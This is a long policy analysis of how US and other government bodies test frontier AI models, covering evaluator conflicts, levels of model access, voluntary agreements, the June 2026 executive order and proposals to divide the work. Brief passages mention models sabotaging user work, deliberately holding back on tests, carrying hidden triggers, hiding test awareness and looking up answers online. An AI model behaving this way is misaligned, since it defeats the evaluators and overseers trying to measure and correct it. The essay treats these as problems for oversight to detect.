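Hiring from AI companies can create financial conflicts of interest as well as political trouble. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An engineer who owns shares in Anthropic would have to sell them or stay out of tests of its models. She might also have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models, because a bad result could raise the value of her Anthropic shares. Selling can be difficult because private companies often restrict when employees can sell their shares.

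Selling the shares doesn't remove every conflict. The engineer may go easy on former colleagues, or be too harsh to look independent. A two-year tour of duty adds to the problem if she hopes to return to the company afterwards. A ban on rejoining a tested company for a year would reduce the temptation, but it would deter some of the people CAISI most needs.

CAISI could ask a company's former employees to explain how its models work and have others choose the tests and score the results. It could also publish each tester's past employers alongside the report. But CAISI has perhaps two dozen staff and agreements with five leading developers, so it may not have enough experienced testers without ties to the company whose model they are testing.

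## Can it test models that developers control?

CAISI sees an unreleased American model only when the developer agrees, and largely on the developer's terms. More staff and money would not give it a right to see these models.

In ordinary calibration, the laboratory rather than the manufacturer controls the instrument during the test. A company ships its voltmeter to the laboratory, where a technician notes the serial number, applies voltages she chooses and keeps the meter until she is satisfied with the readings. The manufacturer can't adjust it halfway through. NIST had similar control in its face recognition tests, because developers handed over finished programs.

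A frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers, and evaluators send it questions over the internet. The developer decides when their access starts and ends, which version they get, how many questions they may ask in a day and which safety filters are running. Evaluators often can't tell whether customers later receive the version they tested.

### A week or a month

Outside evaluators often get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

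Suppose the developer allows 300 long runs a day, and the evaluator is looking for a rare fault, such as a model that sabotages the user's work. If the fault occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

which is about 5% when r = 3/n. After five days and 1,500 runs without a fault, she can rule out rates above roughly 0.2%. After 20 days and 6,000 runs she can rule out rates above 0.05%, which would still allow 500 faults in every million uses. Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

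The extra weeks may matter more because they let the evaluator improve the test. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or rerun tests that failed. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation. The evaluator can partly guard against this by repeating some of her tests on the released product.

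### What each level of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and lets her train the model further on her own data. White-box access lets her inspect and change the internals, much as she could with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Developers can also share internal records, such as their own test results.

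| What the developer provides | What the evaluator can do | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, after release | Use the model as a customer would | What the product does with its safeguards on |
| The same interface before release | Report problems while the developer can still fix them | Whether the planned product has obvious faults |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Test skills that the product would refuse to show | A better lower bound on what the model can do |
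| Reasoning traces | Read the model's working | Whether it failed, refused, cheated or noticed the test |
| Word probabilities and further training | Measure small chances and try to bring out hidden skills | A tighter estimate and a higher lower bound |
| Internal records | Compare her results with the developer's | Whether the developer's safety claims hold up |
| Weights, or equivalent access | Examine and alter the model's inner workings | The best available evidence that it lacks a skill or isn't hiding one |

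Limited access mainly weakens the evidence from negative results. If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly has the skill to do so, however little the evaluator knows about the model. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of budget or held back on purpose. Deeper levels of access help the evaluator tell these explanations apart.

Grey-box access can also make results more precise. In the earlier example of a benchmark with 200 questions, one run of each question gives a standard uncertainty for the wider population of

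√((0.12 + 0.09) / 200) ≈ 3.2 points

If the evaluator can read off the probability of a right answer to each question, the scatter between runs disappears:

√(0.12 / 200) ≈ 2.4 points

This is as good as running the test an unlimited number of times, but only for models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, its answer depends on reasoning that varies from run to run, so the tester still has to repeat the test.

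Time and depth of access can only partly substitute for each other. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities needs fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But one with only black-box access might never find a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, even with a full description of the training data. The evidence for white-box methods comes from open models, where they have uncovered dangerous skills that ordinary questioning missed. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

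Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who tests several companies' models may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that never releases the weights.

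### What CAISI's agreements provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that each company's memorandum set up a framework for access to its major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

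On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also cover testing before and after release. The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings, and CAISI said that evaluators from across the government may take part. It said that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced safeguards, but not that they must. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2026 one contains a minimum number of days, a list of records that developers have to share or a rule on who may publish the results.

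Developers have sometimes given institutes extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes early versions of its safety filters, the filters' scores, and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Anthropic also shared documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

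OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. This access helped CAISI's staff understand the system before they tested the released version and found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

This work made the products safer, so voluntary access can be very useful. But outsiders know about these tests mainly because the companies chose to describe them, and a company is more likely to describe a flaw it has fixed than one it hasn't.

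White House officials told CAISI to remove the May announcement, according to the unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times reprint. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reported that the announcement's link led to an error message by 11 May. The announcement's text survives in an email bulletin.

Removing a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google was working with the government's voluntary process for pre-release access when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. But the removal left outsiders with even less information about terms that were already vague.

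### Why the public reports concern Chinese models

Open-weight models are much easier to test. CAISI could install DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers and keep it for as long as it liked. DeepSeek couldn't set a deadline, change the version or read the questions. The joint test of Kimi K3 took place before Moonshot released the model's files, and it was limited to hacking partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Leading Chinese developers often release their models' files, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. This helps explain why CAISI's published reports concern Chinese models.

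However, access doesn't fully explain which models CAISI chooses for full reports. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, so it had enough access to American models to report their scores. It could also have written a full report on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, without asking permission. It used gpt-oss only for comparison, probably because the White House had told it to assess foreign competitors.

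CAISI may also hesitate to criticize companies because it depends on their goodwill. If it published an embarrassing report about an unreleased model, the company might give it less time with the next one. There is no public evidence that a company has punished CAISI in this way.

### The UK institute loses a model

If being part of NIST made CAISI's access to models less secure, an institute outside the metrology system should have more secure access. The UK AI Security Institute is a good test because it has far more money and staff than CAISI, and Anthropic gave both deep access in 2025.

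The institute's access to models had never been complete. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November. But Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

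On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute later wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

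A test after launch can still find flaws, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute missed the period before launch when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered the report on 25 September. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* adds that the request would have applied until the US government had tested the models, and that Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior American official. The British government never confirmed a wider loss of access, and only weeks earlier the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. So the report may be right about the request, but it does not show how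 far the companies complied.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He had spent the previous weeks negotiating with the US government and the developers. He didn't name all the models, so his announcement doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked about future access, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

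The institute's skill and budget did not prevent these problems. Britain has no leading developer and no law that gives the institute a right to test models. When a member of Parliament asked in 2025 whether the government would give the institute legal powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

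### Private evaluators and the European Commission

Private evaluators also need a developer's permission to test its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Several coauthors work for private evaluators, so they know the problem first-hand, but their organizations would also benefit from more auditing.

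Such access can still be extensive. On the day Semafor covered the British dispute, Anthropic promised a private institute "wide-ranging access," according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. A developer may therefore choose to show a private group more than it shows an allied government.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. They point out that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors. But the law generally requires listed companies to hire a financial auditor, so financial auditors are in a stronger position than AI evaluators.

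The European Commission has legal powers that the others lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

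These powers have limits. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission probably couldn't demand a model like Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only in the United States. A US export order could also forbid a company from giving European officials access. And a company under a legal order may hand over only what the order lists. Government testers learned a lot from their daily contact with Anthropic, which would be hard to compel.

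### Law and bargaining power

The US government has shown that it can put great pressure on developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from a British defense think tank, describes a letter sent to Anthropic on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it would have had trouble complying otherwise.

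Mythos returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's broad release, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

Officials still describe cooperation as voluntary, and R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* uses the same word for the early access offered under the June executive order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this language with the government's shutdown of Anthropic's product. That shutdown gives other developers a strong reason to cooperate.

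Export controls are an awkward way to get a model tested, because they let the government cut off access but don't directly entitle it to inspect anything. The government's rules for the process are also secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework it had just reviewed with the companies.

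Moving CAISI elsewhere in the government would not by itself improve its access to models. Lutnick, who issued the June order, also oversees NIST, so CAISI is already part of the department that has used the strongest legal tool against a developer, although CAISI doesn't control that tool. An agency with its own legal right to test models would have better access than CAISI has now, but Congress could give that right to CAISI as easily as to another agency.

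Commercial scales show how such a right could work. Most American states require a new type of scale to have a certificate before shops may use it, so manufacturers submit samples for testing whatever they think of the laboratory. A similar rule for AI would specify which models a developer must submit, for how long and with what access, and what happens if it refuses.

### What a reputation for discretion adds

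NIST's reputation for guarding proprietary information can help once a developer is willing or required to cooperate. A developer that expects an evaluator to keep its secrets may offer internal records or deeper access that it would refuse to a less familiar body. OpenAI listed metrology, machine learning and national security among the expertise it values in its government partners.

The advantage looks modest. Anthropic offered the same kinds of sensitive material to the UK institute, which has no tradition in metrology. US law makes it a crime for any federal employee to disclose trade secrets without authorization, so developers would keep that protection if CAISI moved to another agency. The May agreements also let evaluators from other government agencies take part. A developer therefore has to trust those agencies as well as NIST, and some of them may want its secrets for purposes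 other than testing.

NIST could add more by developing testing methods that require less trust. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. One such method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the evaluator loads the test questions, and both agree on the program that will run. The enclave releases only the agreed results, so the evaluator can't copy the weights and the developer can't train on the questions. The enclave could also confirm which version of the model it ran.

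Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves require every party to be online at the same time. If the tools improve, an evaluator could regain some of the control that a technician has over a voltmeter on her bench, though the developer would still have to agree to load the model.

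## Who else could lead, and could the work be divided?

NIST's problems with money, access and political pressure justify choosing a different leader only if that leader would have fewer of them. The main candidates are the security agencies, a dedicated institute like Britain's, a regulator like the European Union's AI Office, and private evaluators working at developers' invitation.

| | CAISI | NSA | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
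|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor | Good methods, applied unevenly | Great skill at hacking, but secret methods | Good statistics and realistic hacking tests | Depends partly on contractors | Varies between evaluators |
| Independence | From companies, less so from the White House | From companies, but part of the military | From companies, but part of a ministry | From companies, but part of the European Commission | From governments, but not from developers |
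| Openness | Methods and some results | Very little | Methods and many results | Rules, but not company records | Whatever the contract allows |
| Speed | About a week for a joint test | Up to 30 days of early access | About a week for the same joint test | Slow if a company resists | Days or weeks, as the developer decides |
| Staff and money | Perhaps two dozen people | Many security experts, fewer in AI | More than three times CAISI's staff | Staff who also enforce other parts of the AI Act | Small teams, but free to set pay |
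| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, under a presidential order | Voluntary, with a recent gap | Legal right, for models on the EU market | By invitation |

Every government body in the table answers to politicians, so moving the work between them would change the kind of political pressure more than the amount. The bodies differ more in openness and access. Only the EU AI Office can demand to see a model, and the NSA publishes almost nothing about its tests. The UK institute does as well as CAISI or better on most rows, but it has also had to rely on developers' goodwill.

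### What the June order set up

The security agencies need the closest look because President Trump has already given them part of the job. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave 60 days to three bodies: the Treasury, the NSA, and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. They had to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and design a voluntary framework for developers. The process works roughly like this:

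1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies assess the model's hacking skills with the classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides what counts as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks.
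4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.
5. The developer releases the model when it likes. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory license.

The three agencies had to consult NIST's director when they designed the benchmark and the framework. But NIST isn't among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about which models are covered. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, noted that the final decision went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

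The order's wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a think tank response, Rosen and O'Brien take the order to mean that the director also decides which models cross that threshold.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that Trump pulled it in May over concerns that the wait would hurt American companies competing with China.

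The Treasury is a surprising choice for a prominent role in testing AI models' hacking skills. It also leads a new clearinghouse where companies and agencies share the software flaws that AI finds. Ferren suggests the administration chose the Treasury because it is one of the few agencies with enough capacity left. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also says the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks.

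### The case for the NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it knows which attacks work against real targets. This knowledge could help with one of the hardest problems in AI evaluation, determining whether a test score predicts harm. A civilian tester can report that a model exploited 20 of 41 browser flaws, but an NSA analyst may also know whether foreign spies already have tools that do the same thing, and so how much the model would add to their abilities.

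Nguyen argues that AI developers see existential risk everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which risks matter in practice. He thinks security officials don't know AI well enough to distinguish new threats from familiar ones, so both groups would benefit from working together.

There is also a reasonable argument for a secret benchmark. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions, although NIST can withhold the questions without classifying them.

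The NSA's expertise is narrow, however. It would be an odd choice to judge whether a model helps someone grow a virus, and the order doesn't ask it to. The NSA's AI unit, the Super Intelligence Security Center, exists to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry, which is a smaller task than evaluating models for everyone. Researchers at the think tank want the government to consider biological, chemical and nuclear risks too, as well as models' ability to speed up AI research. They also want it to examine models that companies use internally but never release.

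People who are good at hacking aren't necessarily good at testing language models. Nguyen writes that the national security community has "no established tradecraft" for this, partly because a model's abilities change with its tools and with every update. The NSA would face the same elicitation problems as CAISI and compete for the same few people.

It could also have a lot of models to test. According to R&D World (2026), one tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If five developers each released a covered model every 49 days and the government used the full 30 days for each, the average number under review at any time would be

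5 × 30 / 49 ≈ 3.1

At the 2023 pace it would have been 0.9. The estimate for 2026 is probably too high, because some releases are minor updates that the NSA might not treat as covered. But three models at once would strain a small team, since each needs its own agent setup and someone to read its transcripts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money and doesn't settle which organizations should handle technical tasks such as developing the benchmark. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could create a target for attackers.

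### Thirty records, none released

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It then went over the contents with companies at staff-level meetings. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies will get the details. Even allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

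On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, but not the NSA or NIST.

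A White House spokesperson argued that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents on 30 October.

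Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government listed as the record of its legal authority.
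- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark than for the framework. A spy could learn from the test tasks what the NSA can detect, but would learn much less from a document about how long the government keeps a model, who may see it and how officials protect trade secrets. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The customer lists may deserve protection, but the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions, so a judge may still order the government to release some of the records.

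More broadly, Hickok objects that nobody outside the process can check it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. She contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where officials publish criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. Congress can still investigate classified programs, and some members have the clearances to do so. But smaller developers and independent researchers can't find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair gave them good reason to want to check.

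### A ministry, a regulator and a network

In 2023 the British government placed its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also owns NPL, the metrology institute. The department could have given NPL the job but built a new team instead, starting with a task force that recruited from AI companies and universities. NPL contributes to AI standards through a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute and the national standards body. The new institute quickly became good at testing, but it has also had far more money than CAISI, so its success is only weak evidence that ministries are better places for AI evaluation than metrology institutes. The new institute has no more legal protection than CAISI.

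The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its legal powers give it a stronger claim to model access than any institute that has to ask. But companies may be less candid with an office that can fine them, and a body that writes guidance, tests models and punishes violations has a lot of influence over the evidence it relies on. The office has sought outside contractors to help assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. It can also draw on the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which makes certified reference materials at a laboratory in Belgium.

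In 2025, France combined existing bodies into a network called the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which has no separate legal status. Its members include the metrology laboratory LNE, the computer science institute Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and a government team that analyzes digital platforms. LNE brings knowledge of measurement and experience with AI systems, which it has tested since 2008. It doesn't have to become expert in hacking because the cybersecurity agency already is. But no single member is responsible for the result. Defense officials in the prime minister's office and economic officials in the economy ministry steer the network. INESIA has published much less on frontier models than the UK institute, so it is too early to say how well the combination works.

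### Evaluators that developers invite

Private evaluators have some advantages. They can pay more than a government, hire people without a long security check and publish their doubts. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three very different time horizons and endorsed none of them, making it more open about its limits than most official documents. METR also says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

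Interest in such evaluators grew in the autumn of 2026. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promoted the evaluators' work, and on 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement in which the companies promise risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations.

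One page leaves out most of what determines the quality of an evaluation, such as how long it lasts, what access the evaluator gets and who can publish the results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

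A private evaluator can run excellent tests but can't easily lead, because a developer that dislikes its demands can turn to another evaluator. A nonprofit also can't decide for a whole country how much risk is acceptable, because nobody elected it and other evaluators don't have to follow its rules.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing has if companies are supposed to set up their own evaluation teams or hire outsiders. One answer is that somebody has to check whether those evaluators are competent, as metrology institutes have long done for other laboratories.

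### Who would do which job

A government could split the five jobs that "leading" can mean. A metrology institute would set methods, keep reference tasks and compare evaluators. Other bodies would test new models, and an authority with legal powers would decide on releases.

In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted NIST to concentrate on the science of measuring models, so that industries and agencies could apply its methods to their own uses of AI. The AI Action Plan, which he helped write that July, directed NIST to publish guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI for their own missions. A hospital regulator, for example, would know more than NIST about which mistakes harm patients. But the plan also directed CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, so it didn't confine NIST to methods. The June 2026 order moved part of that testing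 to the security agencies without specifying what should happen to CAISI's share.

The United States already divides the work of regulating shop scales. NIST publishes the technical requirements in a handbook, states adopt them as law, and state and local inspectors test the scales and reject faulty ones. NIST therefore doesn't make enforcement decisions about individual shops.

Encryption products are a closer parallel because private laboratories do the testing. NIST publishes the security requirements and accredits the laboratories. A manufacturer chooses a laboratory and pays it to test a product. Officials from NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, which the product needs before US federal agencies can buy it to protect sensitive information. The review discourages laboratories from being lenient with their customers. It has also caused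 delays, and in recent years many manufacturers have waited more than a year for a certificate. A frontier model could be obsolete by then, so any similar review for AI would have to be much faster.

If AI evaluation were divided this way, NIST might keep a secret set of hacking tasks and a fixed copy of an older open model. An evaluator would have to run the tasks on the old model before it could test new models for the government. If experienced evaluators find that the old model solves about 62% of the tasks, but a new evaluator gets only 50%, the new evaluator's agent setup is probably too weak. The evaluator should fix it before anyone relies on its claim that a newer model lacks some dangerous skill.

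When a developer finishes a model, two approved evaluators test it with different setups and report their results and uncertainties. The authority then compares the results with thresholds it published in advance. If it approves the model despite a bad result, outsiders can tell that the authority, not the evaluators, is responsible.

This arrangement could include the NSA. NIST can't publish a comparison based on the NSA's classified tasks, but the NSA's testers could run NIST's tasks on the old model, and NIST could publish the score they get. The public would learn whether the NSA is good at eliciting a model's abilities without learning what is in the classified benchmark.

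Dividing the work would also reduce political pressure on NIST, since officials who want a model released would have less reason to pressure the people who write statistical guidance. Those officials could still pressure the testers and the authority. Disputes over methods can also be political, for example if a change to the token budget would move a popular model across a threshold.

### Proposals to strengthen the order

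Some researchers want to divide the work within the June order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from existing research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government's program for approving cloud services works similarly.

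These centers have secure buildings, technical staff and existing contracts, so they could start sooner than the proposed national AI laboratory. They also don't depend on money from AI developers. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the centers, so those centers would not be fully independent of the agency whose judgment they are supposed to check.

The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Published criteria would be useful because early access to a powerful model gives a company an advantage over competitors, and the government now chooses the partners in secret. But this is a modest role for NIST, which would define who deserves access to a model and have no part in measuring what the model can do.

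Theo Bearman, a researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, would open the testing itself to qualified outside evaluators. He doubts that the government can keep up with the number and pace of new models on its own. He also wants the agencies to use the full 30 days for testing and to say in advance how developers should respond to the results. Otherwise, a developer could receive a worrying result on day 29 and release the model on day 31.

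None of these proposals settles who makes the final decision. If the 30 days run out before the government finishes testing, or if the two sides disagree about a flaw, the order lets the developer go ahead. The Brennan Center thinks developers would hesitate to do so after the export controls on Anthropic's models. Fear of retaliation may restrain developers, but it gives them little idea of what would satisfy the government.

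Only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test or license models, as the Brennan Center points out. It could start from existing proposals, such as a 2025 bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment and a 2026 discussion draft on security testing and transparency, both listed by the Congressional Research Service.

The administration is shifting more of the decisions to security officials. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to advise him on matters including standards for advanced models. It may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

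### Would NIST lose its skill?

The main objection to dividing the work is that, without testing frontier models, an institute will soon forget how to test them and will then write poor methods. Much of what evaluators know about testing comes from doing it. CAISI's staff ran the tests and read the transcripts, and that is how they learned that GPT-5 was looking up solutions online. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator has to look at every step to notice serious mistakes along the way. Someone who saw only the final scores would have no reason to change the method.

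Metrology supports this objection. Besides writing instructions for weighing, NIST runs its own Kibble balance and compares its masses with those of other institutes. Its staff use that experience when they advise state laboratories.

Encryption is a partial counterexample to the idea that an institute must do its own testing to keep its expertise. NIST leaves most product testing to private laboratories, but its cryptographers have kept up with their field by running open competitions and studying the designs, which they can do because the designs are public. A team that stopped testing the leading American AI models before release would lose much more knowledge, because the inner workings of those models are not public.

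NIST could still practice on open models, which it doesn't need permission to install. One independent analysis put these models about 4 to 10 months behind closed ones, depending on the kind of test. If time horizons double every four months, that lag is 1 to 2.5 doublings, so open models' time horizons would be about a half to a sixth as long as those at the frontier. Open models are good enough for work on error bars and grading, but relying on them is riskier for studying whether models recognize tests, because the most capable models may be the first to get good at hiding that they do.

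A better solution is for NIST to repeat a sample of the evaluations that others perform. Five developers with a release every 49 days would produce

5 × 365 / 49 ≈ 37

models a year. If NIST retested one in five, it would do seven or eight evaluations a year, about as many reports on frontier models as it expects to publish in 2027 if it gets the extra money it asked for. The evaluators wouldn't know in advance which of their results NIST would check, which gives them a reason to be careful with all of them. NIST would need the same access as the original evaluators, so the developers' agreements or a law would have to provide for it.

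If NIST gave up testing altogether, it would also lose the part of CAISI that performs best. Some of the testers would probably leave, since working with unreleased models is a large part of the job's appeal.

Dividing the work also takes more people than keeping it together. The testers, the team that checks them and the authority that decides on releases would all need someone who understands elicitation. Splitting two dozen people across three agencies would leave each with too few to run a serious test. A government with a small budget might do better to keep one team, with different managers for methods and testing, and have an outside body make release decisions. Britain has a larger team and could divide the work more fully, and NPL already belongs to the same ministry as the institute whose work it would check.
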